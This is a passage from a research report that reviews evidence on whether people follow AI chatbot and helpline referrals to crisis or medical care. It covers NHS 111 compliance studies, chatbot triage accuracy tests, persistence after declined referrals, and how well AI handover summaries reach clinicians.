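It may help even less for people who have already tried a helpline and disliked it. Coppersmith and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Koko trial, adapted the exchange for a two-week phone study of 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts. Whenever participants reported more than minimal suicidal intent, they received an offer of crisis services and questions about barriers on their phones, at most once a day. Participants responded 192 times. In the 165 follow-up surveys they completed an hour later, nobody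 reported using a crisis service.

There was no control group, and an hour is a short time. Separate daily surveys recorded three uses of crisis support, including one call to a crisis line. Still, the participants' reasons for not using a service matter. The most common was that they did not think it would help, and the 25 people who had called a crisis line before the study rated its helpfulness at an average of 1.1 out of 5. Their obstacle was past experience, which a message about misconceptions does not address.

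### What happens after other referrals

Human counsellors also lose many people at this step. Gould and colleagues, as summarised by Hoffberg and colleagues, interviewed 654 callers whom counsellors on a US crisis line had referred to health care. About two weeks after the call, on average, 41.9 percent had followed through. The rate was 76.7 percent among callers already in treatment and 26.1 percent among the rest. It was also much higher among callers with health insurance (59.6 percent) than among those without (35.6 percent), and rewording a referral will not help someone afford an appointment.

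The 41.9 percent figure describes callers who had already reached a counsellor, and attending an appointment takes more effort than sending a text message, so it is not a benchmark for a chatbot. It matters because people often contact a crisis line first and then go on to treatment. If 20 percent of a chatbot's users reached a crisis line, the line referred all of them to treatment and 42 percent of those went, only about 8 percent of the original group would reach treatment. An operator whose aim is treatment therefore has to follow users beyond the first call.

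One finding also raises the possibility of harm. *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help-seeking, care receipt* (2020) followed 126,060 people whom Bing had directed to online mental health questionnaires. People who used questionnaires with a referral to in-person care were more likely to search afterwards for ways to end their lives. The hazard ratio was 1.727, meaning that among people who had not yet made such a search, the rate of making one at any given time was about 73 percent higher for those whose questionnaires included a referral.

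A referral could conceivably have this effect, for instance by convincing someone that they were seriously ill when they couldn't get the help on offer. But the researchers didn't assign people to questionnaires at random. Websites that refer users to in-person care may attract people who are more unwell, and Bing may direct people to different websites depending on how desperate their searches sound. The researchers also examined several features of the websites and six kinds of later search, and making more comparisons raises the chance that one will stand out by luck. They rightly called for large randomised trials. The finding is a good reason to measure distress after a referral, but not to stop making referrals.

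### Why people decline

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written testimony from 53 US adults about why they had turned to a chatbot instead of a person in a crisis. Thirty-two percent had no access to a professional or a friend at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. Another 33 percent feared being judged, and 26 percent did not want to be a burden. Some had nobody to turn to because the crisis was about the person they would normally have talked to. One, for example, was having problems with the boyfriend who was their only support.

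None of the 53 participants reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. Some people referred this way could still be reaching helplines. The researchers recruited people who had turned to AI and asked each about one memorable occasion, so someone who took a chatbot's advice and called a helpline straight away may have been less likely to take part. Only four participants described active suicidal thoughts at the time, and the others may not have thought a crisis line was for them.

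In the testimonies, 20 percent of respondents sought professional care after talking to the chatbot, and 18 percent talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One calmed down enough to call their regular therapist in the morning. An operator that counted only contacts with the helpline would record all of these as failures. For a crisis referral, the reach rate should include contact with anybody able to help, and a follow-up message should ask specifically about friends and therapists, not only about the listed services.

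Several of the barriers call for a different referral rather than more persuasion. Among the Koko users who were unlikely to use the services, 53.1 percent said they just wanted to chat and 13.7 percent said they had no phone. A text or web chat service suits the first group better than a phone line, and web chat may be the only option for the second. When Coppersmith and colleagues let people choose, they asked 81 times for services they could text and 19 times for services they could call. Other fears are well founded. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents was not out as LGBTQ+ and lived among people who were hostile to LGBTQ+ identities, so a suggestion to talk to family could have made matters worse.

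### How far a chatbot should persist

People who decline a referral usually keep talking to the chatbot. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, audited how 17 chatbots from eight companies respond, using 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026. The opening disclosures ranged from a passive wish to be dead to a stated intention to act. The scripted user then refused each referral, up to ten times, and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

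Every conversation contained a referral, and in all but eight it came in the chatbot's first reply. The 17 chatbots were nearly identical on that measure, which is close to what California's law requires of companion chatbots. They diverged after users first refused the referral. The researchers defined persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. Average persistence ranged from 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The newer version persisted less in all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, but the data don't show why.

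The persistence score stopped counting at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that left the subject for one turn got the same score as one that never came back to it. Claude Opus 5.5 recommended outside help again in 76 percent of conversations after the change of subject, and it asked about the user's safety in virtually every reply while the user was refusing. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which would rank far ahead on persistence alone, asked about safety in 2 percent of its replies at that stage.

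The audit's main limitation is that it measured how chatbots behave, not what happens to users. The user was a script that refused in the same ten sentences whatever the chatbot wrote, so no reply could have persuaded it. It also could not call a helpline, feel worse or close the window in annoyance. The researchers reached the models through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and safety features that a consumer app may add, such as the helpline banners in ChatGPT and Claude. The scores are therefore not evidence of whether more or fewer people get help.

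The best reason to raise a referral again is that a first refusal often isn't final. In the Koko trial, most of the treatment-group users who reported using a service had first said they were unlikely to. The danger can also grow during a conversation, and a chatbot cannot be with the user in person. A chatbot that stops referring may also become a substitute for the service. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped referring sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80).

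But repeating a referral can drive people away. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. Someone who closes the window out of frustration loses the chatbot's help without gaining a counsellor's. When referrals have this effect, enough of the people referred must reach a counsellor for the referrals to do good on balance. A chatbot that continues the conversation while offering the helpline avoids most of this loss, though there is no good estimate of how many people would then put off the call.

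A chatbot can keep referring a user to outside help while continuing to support them, so the choice between the two is partly a false one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending outside help through an average of 8.17 refusals, and it offered to continue the conversation in 94.6 percent of its replies during that phase. Gemini 3.7 Flash offered to continue in 0.7 percent. Deciding what a second referral should contain is harder than deciding whether to repeat the referral or continue the support.

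In the audit, the follow-up mostly repeated the first referral. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, 173 (2.0 percent) asked what was getting in the way. Nepal and colleagues contrast this with gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople to persuade a person in a suicidal crisis to accept help, partly by working through the obstacles. The Dutch trial gives reason to doubt that a prepared answer to each obstacle will change much. But asking about obstacles can at least help determine whether to suggest a text line, a friend or a call to the therapist in the morning.

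If a user refuses a referral, the most defensible policy on this evidence is for the chatbot to keep talking, ask once what is stopping them, suggest something that fits the answer, and raise the referral again if the danger seems to grow. This is still a guess, because Nepal and colleagues call the right response to a refusal an open question, and none of these studies randomly assigned real users to more or less persistent chatbots.

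A trial could do that without withholding a referral from anyone. Every user would get the same first referral and the same emergency procedure. After a refusal, the chatbot would repeat the referral in every reply for one group and follow the more selective policy for the other. The main outcome would be whether the user talked within 24 hours to any person able to help. The researchers would also report distress the next day, and would give a range to allow for people who don't answer. They would have to count everyone who refused, including those who closed the window. Otherwise, repeating the referral could appear to get a larger share of users to help simply because the most reluctant users in that group had left.

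## Check whether patients sent to medical care go, and what happens next

Staff at a medical helpline usually know who their patients are, whereas crisis lines often promise not to ask who is calling. If a nurse tells a man with chest pain to go to an emergency department, researchers can later look for him in the hospital's records, a method called record linkage. The study of the US Veterans Crisis Line used this method, and other researchers have used it to follow millions of medical calls.

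Most of those calls went to people rather than an AI, but the calls are still useful to anyone evaluating a health chatbot because these helplines also make referrals.

### How linkage works and where it goes wrong

The helpline first has to record what it advised. Researchers then find the same patient in other services' records, decide which later visits to link to the call, and check whether those visits fit the advice. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, did this for NHS 111, England's telephone helpline for urgent problems that are not emergencies. They matched records by health service number and date of birth, or by combinations of name, sex, date of birth and postcode when a record had no valid number.

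If a patient went to hospital but their records don't match, they look like someone who stayed at home. Failed matches therefore make people told to go to hospital seem less compliant than they were, and people told to look after themselves seem more compliant. Tran, Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, missed 0.43 percent of links in their study of an Australian helpline, while an earlier Canadian study missed 22 percent. In Canada, 52.3 percent of callers told to attend an emergency department did so, compared with 68.6 percent in Australia. Compliance with self-care advice was higher in Canada, at 83.7 percent compared with 77.5 percent in Australia.

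Missed links would produce both differences. If the Canadian researchers missed 22 percent of the visits, the true Canadian figure for emergency advice would be about 67 percent (52.3 ÷ 0.78), almost the same as Australia's. Missed links can't be the whole explanation, though, because 43 percent of the Canadian patients were under four years old and the Australians were all at least 45.

Patients who get care outside the linked records look as if they never went, just as they do when a match fails. Tran and colleagues had no data from some small rural hospitals and little from neighbouring states. They warn that rural patients, who seemed less likely to follow advice, may have gone somewhere the data didn't cover.

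The researchers also have to choose how long to wait for a visit, because a short window misses people who go late and a long one includes visits for other problems. The choice seems to matter little for emergency advice. Of the 1,638 Australian calls that ended with advice to go to an emergency department immediately, 1,124 were followed by a hospital record within 24 hours. Extending the window to 48 hours would have added only 13 emergency visits. Advice to see a family doctor needs a longer window, since the first available appointment may be days away.

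### What London callers did

Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, linked NHS 111 calls made in London between October 2013 and September 2017. They grouped each patient's contacts into sequences about the same complaint instead of using a fixed time window. They counted a caller as having followed the advice if the next contact in the sequence was with the recommended kind of service.

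Of 137,897 callers told to attend an emergency department, 42 percent went there next. Another 15 percent contacted an out-of-hours family doctor service, 7 percent went to an urgent care centre or similar clinic, and 34 percent had no recorded contact with any service. Callers followed advice to see a family doctor or use other community care 35 percent of the time, and self-care advice 83 percent of the time. Ambulance dispatches led to a recorded ambulance response in 69 percent of cases.

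These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The 42 percent figure uses a strict definition, under which a man with chest pain who went to an urgent care centre counts as ignoring the advice. About 65 percent of the callers told to attend an emergency department contacted some health service other than NHS 111. The ambulance figure is a poor measure of callers' choices, because the call handler can dispatch an ambulance directly and the ambulance service can downgrade the request.

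The 35 percent figure for family doctors is probably much too low because the linked records covered out-of-hours doctors but not ordinary daytime practices. Someone who saw their own doctor the next morning would appear not to have seen one.

The figure for self-care has the opposite problem. The analysis counted callers as having followed self-care advice if no further contact appeared in the records. That group includes callers who recovered, but also any who paid for a private doctor or died at home before anyone called for help. The data included only deaths in hospital, and the analysis did not separate patients who died from those who lived.

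The largest gap in the data is the advice itself, which was missing for 2,391,591 of the 3,579,786 sequences (66.8 percent). The researchers could not find out why. Callers behaved similarly whether or not their advice was recorded, which is somewhat reassuring. An emergency department was the next contact in 12.0 percent of sequences without recorded advice and 11.3 percent of those with it, while no contact followed in 54.6 percent and 53.3 percent, respectively. But nobody can tell whether the two groups received the same advice. The study's overall finding, that callers followed the advice in 49 percent of calls, is based on 759,138 sequences, about a fifth of the total.

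### Yorkshire callers who went without being told to

Lewis and colleagues studied the same helpline over almost the same years in another region, Yorkshire and the Humber. Their data covered 3.6 million calls about adults, and the advice was missing for 0.4 percent of them. Of the callers told to attend an emergency department, 68.6 percent did so within 48 hours.

Part of the gap between 42 and 68.6 percent must come from the different definitions. The Yorkshire study counted patients even if they saw a family doctor first, whereas the London study counted them only if they went to the emergency department next. The regions may also differ in how easily patients can get to a hospital. An operator that wants to compare its chatbot with NHS 111 should therefore choose one study's definition in advance.

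The Yorkshire study is more informative about callers who sought more urgent care than they were advised to. Among callers advised to look after themselves or seek primary care, such as a family doctor or pharmacist, 10.5 percent (289,748) went to an emergency department within 48 hours. The researchers classed a visit as non-urgent if the patient received no investigation, treatment or referral that needed a full emergency department. Only 11.7 percent of these visits were non-urgent, and 36.7 percent ended in hospital admission.

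So most of these people seem to have been right to go. But the test for an urgent visit is generous. If a doctor orders a scan to reassure a worried patient and it finds nothing, the visit still counts as using the department's facilities, even though the patient could have stayed at home. Admission is better evidence of need, although hospitals may also admit frail patients who have nobody to look after them.

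Not all 289,748 had gone against the helpline's advice. A family doctor may have sent some of them to hospital, and others may have been told to go if they got worse. The self-care group included people who hung up before getting any advice, which may partly explain why 18.2 percent of that group went, compared with 8.5 percent of those told to seek primary care.

The helpline sorted callers by risk. Among everyone who received each kind of advice, whether or not they followed it, hospitals admitted 3.8 percent of those given self-care or primary-care advice, 10.9 percent of those told to attend an emergency department and 35.5 percent of those sent an ambulance. The first group still accounted for more than 100,000 admissions, because it included 2.8 million callers. Counting only patients who went to an emergency department is less fair and makes the advice look backwards. Doctors there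 admitted 36.7 percent of those advised to use self-care or primary care and only 15.8 percent of those told to attend, but few people in the first group went, and they were probably the sickest.

### Nurses, call handlers and online forms

In Finland, nurses answer the medical helpline and follow a national protocol with six levels of urgency. Vainio, Eklund and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the performance of telephone triage service*, linked calls about patients from Vantaa with hospital records for 2021. Nurses directed 10,497 patients to an emergency department, and 5,303 of them (50.5 percent) registered there. The researchers had no data on private clinics or daytime primary care, so they can't say how many of the others got care elsewhere.

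*Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys of people who had phoned the helpline with surveys of people who had used its website or app, which give advice without a person involved. Among online users, 67.5 percent said they had followed the advice, compared with 88 percent of telephone users.

| Study | Who or what gave the advice | How researchers knew what patients did | Share of those sent to an emergency department who went |
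|---|---|---|---|
| Nakubulwa and colleagues, London | Call handlers without clinical training, using algorithms | Next recorded contact about the same complaint | 42% |
| Lewis and colleagues, Yorkshire and the Humber | Mostly call handlers, with some clinical advisers | Emergency visit within 48 hours | 68.6% |
| Tran and colleagues, Australia | Nurses using decision software | Hospital record within 24 hours | 68.6% |
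| Vainio and colleagues, Finland | Nurses using a protocol | Emergency registration after the call | 50.5% |
| Turner and colleagues, NHS 111 Online | An online questionnaire | Patients' own reports | Not reported separately; 67.5% followed advice of any kind |

None of these services used a language model. The last is the closest to a chatbot, and the gap of about 20 points suggests that people follow advice less readily when no person gives it. But the comparison has serious weaknesses. Only 12 to 13 percent of telephone users returned the survey, and the researchers estimate a response rate of 0.7 percent for the online service before the pandemic. Telephone users could also say they had partly followed the advice, while online users had to choose yes or no.

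The two groups also had different problems. Without the helpline, 46 percent of telephone users would have called an ambulance or gone to an emergency department, compared with 4 percent of online users. This suggests that online users had milder symptoms, which would give them less reason to follow the advice.

Self-reports also seem to overstate how often people follow advice. The 88 percent is for the same telephone service whose advice Nakubulwa and colleagues, using records, found that callers followed in 49 percent of calls. Missing records probably lower the 49 percent figure, while politeness and the low response rate may raise the 88 percent. The true figure could lie anywhere between them.

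The Australian study adds a reason not to credit the helpline with every visit. Nurses asked callers what they had planned to do before they phoned. In 31.7 percent of the calls that ended with advice to go to an emergency department, the caller had already planned to go to one or to call an ambulance. The odds of going were about 2.6 times as high for those callers as for callers who had planned to stay at home. If a chatbot sends people where they already planned to go, its compliance rate will be high even though it has little effect on what they do.

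Based on these figures, a chatbot operator might expect roughly half to two-thirds of patients sent to an emergency department to go. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* (Pairon, Philips and Verhoeven, 2023) found similar compliance with older digital tools, 57 to 67.5 percent, though some of the studies it drew on measured what people said they intended to do. Compliance could be lower in some settings. In *Examining GP online consultation in a primary care setting in east midlands*, 16 of 40 patients told to seek urgent or emergency care did so.

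A language model may persuade more people to seek care than a form does, since it can answer their objections. But its users may be less likely to go than the helplines' callers, who lived in countries with public health insurance or a national health service. Few of those callers expected a large hospital bill, which gives people a reason to stay at home.

### Tests of health chatbots

Whether patients should follow a chatbot's triage advice depends on how good it is. Under-triage sends a patient to less urgent care than the condition needs, and over-triage sends a patient to more urgent care than it needs. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), six models chose the right level of care 89 percent of the time. But half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a chatbot that sent everyone to an emergency department would have scored 50 percent and never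 under-triaged anyone.

A widely reported test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, produced a much worse result. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 patient descriptions, presented each in 16 versions, and had ChatGPT Health choose between four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department.

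ChatGPT Health under-triaged patients in 33 of 64 responses about two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. In another 128 responses, about stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery, it under-triaged nobody. These results don't show that it misses half of all emergencies, because the rate depends on which conditions are tested. Pooling the two sets would lower it to 17 percent, and adding more strokes would lower it further. The kind of error is more informative than the rate. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but missed patients who were in danger because of how their illness was developing.

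It also recommended more care than necessary in 65 percent of responses about patients who could have stayed at home, mostly a routine appointment and never a visit to an emergency department. Real patients often mention things like a friend's opinion that the problem is nothing serious. In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13.3 percent of responses when such a remark was added, compared with 3.3 percent otherwise.

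*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test's format accounts for some of the measured failures. ChatGPT Health had to answer with a single letter and could not ask a clarifying question. A nurse under the same limits would probably make more mistakes too. The paper compares five models on 17 scenarios, presented both in this exam format and as ordinary patient messages.

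Models also under-triage when they answer in free text, so the format can't explain all under-triage. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three newer chatbots (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Respiratory physicians graded the free-text replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 50 questions that described emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent.

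Those rates amount to 4, 8 and 11 mistakes out of 50 questions. Newer models have come out since. The researchers also asked every question twice. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent replies to 94 percent of the questions and Grok 4.1 to about 85 percent, so a patient who asks again may get different advice.

Software with fixed rules also misses emergencies. Pairon and colleagues describe a study in which 22 symptom checkers under-triaged more than 40 percent of emergencies on average. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the rule-based NHS 111 Online. The chatbots caught all five emergencies but over-triaged a kidney infection. NHS 111 Online classified every non-emergency correctly but missed one emergency, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye, for which it suggested a call with a nurse. Five emergencies are too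 few to determine which approach is safer.

All these tests measure only the quality of the advice, so they don't show what a person does with it. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* by giving 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asking what condition might be involved and what level of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally choose.

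The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice.

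For an evaluator, the control group is the most important part of the study. Without it, readers could have seen that people chose correctly in over 40 percent of cases and assumed that the chatbot had helped. One limit of the trial is that the participants were not ill, so they lacked the fear and first-hand knowledge of someone in pain, and they did not have to go anywhere for care. Another is that the models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old. A newer model may be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out, but only another trial with people could show whether those users then choose better care.

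### Why following the advice may not help

A compliance rate counts everyone who follows the advice, whether or not the advice was right for them. Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 people to an emergency department, 150 of them need to be there, and 700 go. Compliance is 70 percent regardless of which 700 go. If they include 145 of the people in need, patients are sorting themselves well, and only 5 people who need emergency care stay home. If they include only 105, then 45 people stay home with something serious.

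Callers who follow over-cautious advice to go to an emergency department lose part of a day and take up a place in the queue. Of the Yorkshire callers who went as told, 16.5 percent turned out to be non-urgent, a total of 27,231 visits over four years. Over-triage can make emergency departments more crowded, and *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that crowding is associated with worse outcomes. In the net-benefit formula, W is the harm to other people who wait longer. A campaign that raised compliance with over-cautious advice would also raise W.

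Ignoring the advice may do no harm. Turner and colleagues asked 1,169 online users why they had not followed it. Eighteen percent said that their symptoms had improved, and 3 percent that they had got worse. Another 27 percent wanted to wait and see, which is often sensible. These answers are only weak evidence that ignoring the advice is safe, because someone who ended up in intensive care is unlikely to have filled in the survey. A further 24 percent said they had been unable to follow the advice, often because they could not see a family doctor. Booking them an appointment might help, though better triage would not.

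Patients are in the most danger when a chatbot underestimates how urgently they need care (under-triage) and they follow its advice. If it wrongly tells the man with chest pain to rest at home, he is safer ignoring it. London callers followed self-care advice more often than any other kind, which is good only to the extent that the advice was right.

### The outcome data that are missing

Researchers should start with the people who were sent to hospital and did not go, who numbered 75,714 in Yorkshire. They could check how many of them entered hospital by any route over the following weeks and how many died, using death registrations to include deaths at home. If serious outcomes were as rare in this group as among callers advised to see a family doctor, the helpline was probably sending too many people to hospital. If serious outcomes were much more common, the priority would be to find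 out why these patients did not go.

The useful measure for patients who went is whether they received care that could not have waited, such as treatment for a blocked artery. Counting everyone who had any investigation would be too lenient. Clinicians who judge a sample of cases should not know the outcomes. If they do, they will tend to call the advice wrong whenever the patient later became ill, even if nobody could have foreseen the illness.

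Researchers would also need records from daytime family doctors and private clinics, or a survey of a sample of patients where no such records exist. They would then report serious harm, days of illness and hours lost for everyone who received each kind of advice, and separately for those who followed it and those who did not. Today's compliance studies estimate only r in the net-benefit formula. Researchers could use these data to begin estimating H(reached) and H(not reached).

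A health service that offers a chatbot through its patient accounts could collect these data with patients' consent. It should record the final advice from every conversation in a fixed field, with a separate code for users who leave before getting any. This is meant to avoid the missing data in London and the mixing of hang-ups with self-care in Yorkshire.

A health service also sees enough patients to study rare harms. The Yorkshire helpline told about 60,000 callers a year to go to an emergency department, which is enough for a trial to detect a fall in a harm from 2 in 1,000 patients to 1 in 1,000.

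## Check what the receiving person knows about the case

Suppose the man with chest pain does go to the emergency department. The doctor who sees him may not know any of what he has already told the chatbot: when the tightness began, that his left arm aches and that he takes a blood thinner.

Some facts never reach the receiver because the AI left them out of its note or nobody sent one. Others arrive, but the receiver doesn't take them in before they have to act. An operator should measure these two losses separately because they need different remedies. A more complete note won't help a doctor who has no time to read it, and the extra length may make the problem worse.

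### Facts that never arrive

Hospital doctors risk losing facts whenever one shift hands patients to the next. A widely used remedy is I-PASS, which gives the outgoing doctor a fixed order for what to say and write. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans (what might go wrong and what to do about it), and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points so the outgoing doctor can correct any errors.

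*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the method, and counted again for six months at the same time of year. Nurses looked for possible errors in records and staff reports. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

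The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm caused by an error, fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

This is a before-and-after study, so anything else that changed at the hospitals in the meantime could explain part of the fall. The nurses also knew which period they were working in and may have searched less hard in the second one. The researchers had a partial check because they also counted harm that nobody could have prevented, and that rate barely moved (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions). It would probably have fallen too if the wards had admitted healthier children or the nurses had searched less hard. But another safety campaign at the same hospitals would have reduced only preventable harm, as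 I-PASS was meant to, so the check can't rule one out.

Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, the largest category, hardly changed. Besides introducing the five headings, the hospitals gave junior doctors a two-hour workshop and role-play practice, had senior doctors watch them and give feedback, and put up posters on the wards. It isn't clear from the study which of these mattered, so an operator who only copies the headings into a chatbot's template can't count on the same result.

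Many of the same researchers later took I-PASS to 32 hospitals, most of them treating adults or children on general wards. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of written handovers that usually or always contained all five elements rose from 10 to 74 percent. Major harms that junior doctors blamed on a poor handover fell by 47 percent, from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year.

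The 47 percent figure is weaker evidence than the 30 percent from the earlier study. The doctors who reported the harms had just had the training themselves, and about four in ten surveys went unanswered. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and a separate team analysed the data.

A trial in six Argentine pediatric intensive care units had a stronger design. The units adopted I-PASS one after another in a random order, so those still waiting served as controls. Doctors followed the method much more closely after their unit adopted it, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 patient days both with and without it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 26 percent fall to a 34 percent rise, which just excludes the 30 percent fall in the nine-hospital study.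 The result may not apply to ordinary wards, because intensive care staff watch patients so closely that they may notice missing information before it causes harm.

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) also found better notes without a clear benefit to patients. The study analysed 705 electronic handovers, and eight of the nine elements it scored were still better after 18 months. Readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. Many things besides a handover affect whether a patient returns to hospital, so a small benefit would be easy to miss.

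Structured handovers probably prevent some errors, but the evidence that they improve notes is much stronger than the evidence that they improve patients' health. An operator whose AI writes complete notes has therefore not yet shown that its handoffs leave users better off.

An AI's handoff also differs from a change of shift, where the outgoing doctor has usually examined the patient and can answer questions, and the chart stays on the ward. A chatbot has only the information the user typed. Starmer and colleagues warn that more complicated transfers, such as those between hospitals or from hospital to outpatient care, need separate study.

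The receiver's synthesis is the step most likely to be missing, because a note passes in only one direction. In a live transfer, the operator could easily restore it by having the receiver open with a two-sentence account of the problem for the user to correct.

### Facts that arrive too late to use

A person can have all the information on a screen and still not know what is going on. Automation researchers call this a loss of situation awareness. It often affects people who supervise a machine, because watching a process takes less thought than running it.

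An early experiment automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. The researchers thought the loss most likely happened because people were passively receiving information instead of actively working things out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that 30 people in a simulated control task recovered worse from a failure if the automation had taken over carrying out the task.

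Driving studies have timed the recovery. Some cars can drive themselves in good conditions while the driver reads or writes emails, but the driver must take over when the car meets a situation it can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees.

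A driver who has turned the wheel may not be driving well yet. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) therefore used data from two simulator experiments to see how long drivers needed for their driving to stabilise. They also summarise earlier work on this question.

| What researchers timed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From the request to the first deliberate action | 2.72 seconds on average, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
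| From taking over to steady speed and steering | 8 to 10 seconds | Gruden and colleagues |
| From taking over to the driver saying "stable" | Averages of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments | Earlier work summarised by Gruden and colleagues |
| How long about a quarter of drivers kept straying from their lane | More than 5 minutes | Earlier work summarised by Gruden and colleagues |

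A car that allowed only the average time for a takeover would leave some drivers without enough time. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers needed an average of 3.89 seconds to regain control after pressing the takeover button, but the slowest needed 21.20 seconds.

A short deadline also makes people respond faster but less well. In one experiment that Gruden and colleagues describe, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. But a warning can come too early. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm, and their alertness can fade while they wait.

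### What carries over from driving

The timings for drivers don't apply to conversations. A driver has to steer around an obstacle at once, whereas a service agent can usually ask for a minute to read the case and lose only a little goodwill. The agent can also ask the customer what happened.

The driver has the advantage of having been in the car all along. An agent who picks up a chat has never seen the case and may have just closed a different one. The experiments on lost awareness are therefore a poor match for most live transfers, because the agent had no awareness of the case to lose. They better fit a staff member who watches several AI conversations at once and steps in when one goes wrong. They may also apply to a physician who approves one AI prescription renewal after another and then reaches one that needs real thought.

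A clinician who gets a summary the day before an appointment is even less like the driver. The clinician has time to read it and look up the patient's record, and can ask the patient questions at the appointment. If the clinician still arrives knowing nothing about the case, the likely cause is a full schedule or a note sent to the wrong inbox rather than slow human reactions.

The difference between a first action and a competent one probably does carry over. If a call centre rewards agents for replying within 20 seconds, they will send a greeting in time but may still be reading the case when the customer answers. The better measure is the time until the first reply that moves the case forward, such as a correct diagnosis of a billing error. The operator should report times for the slowest tenth of cases as well as the average, since long or complicated conversations take much more reading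 than typical ones.

### AI summaries in a working clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI handover note with real patients. The system, Google's AMIE, asks about symptoms in a text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. At a primary care clinic in Boston, 100 adults talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, which 98 of them attended. The clinician received a transcript of the chat and an automatic summary.

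Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of the 60 (27 percent), they said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or the summary before the appointment. The other 38 visits have no survey, so the share of all visits in which the clinician had a chance to look could be anywhere from 45 percent, if none of the 38 did, to 84 percent, if all of them did.

This happened because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, and research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it to the clinician. Some clinicians also complained that the transcript arrived outside their preparation time, so they had to review the same patient twice. Better software could fix both problems. But this study was closely supervised and had staff assigned to deliver the notes. An operator without that supervision or staff should check how many of its own notes clinicians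 or other recipients open.

In the 44 surveys from clinicians who had been able to look at the preparation, 75 percent rated it as helpful and 57 percent reported that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. In interviews, clinicians described spending less of the visit gathering facts and more of it checking them. They praised the notes as comparable to the work of a third-year medical student.

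These are opinions about the summaries, and the study did not score the summaries for missing or invented facts. Physicians who rated the chats behind the summaries found the medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. A summary can't include the answer to a question the AI never asked, so some information is already missing before anyone writes the summary.

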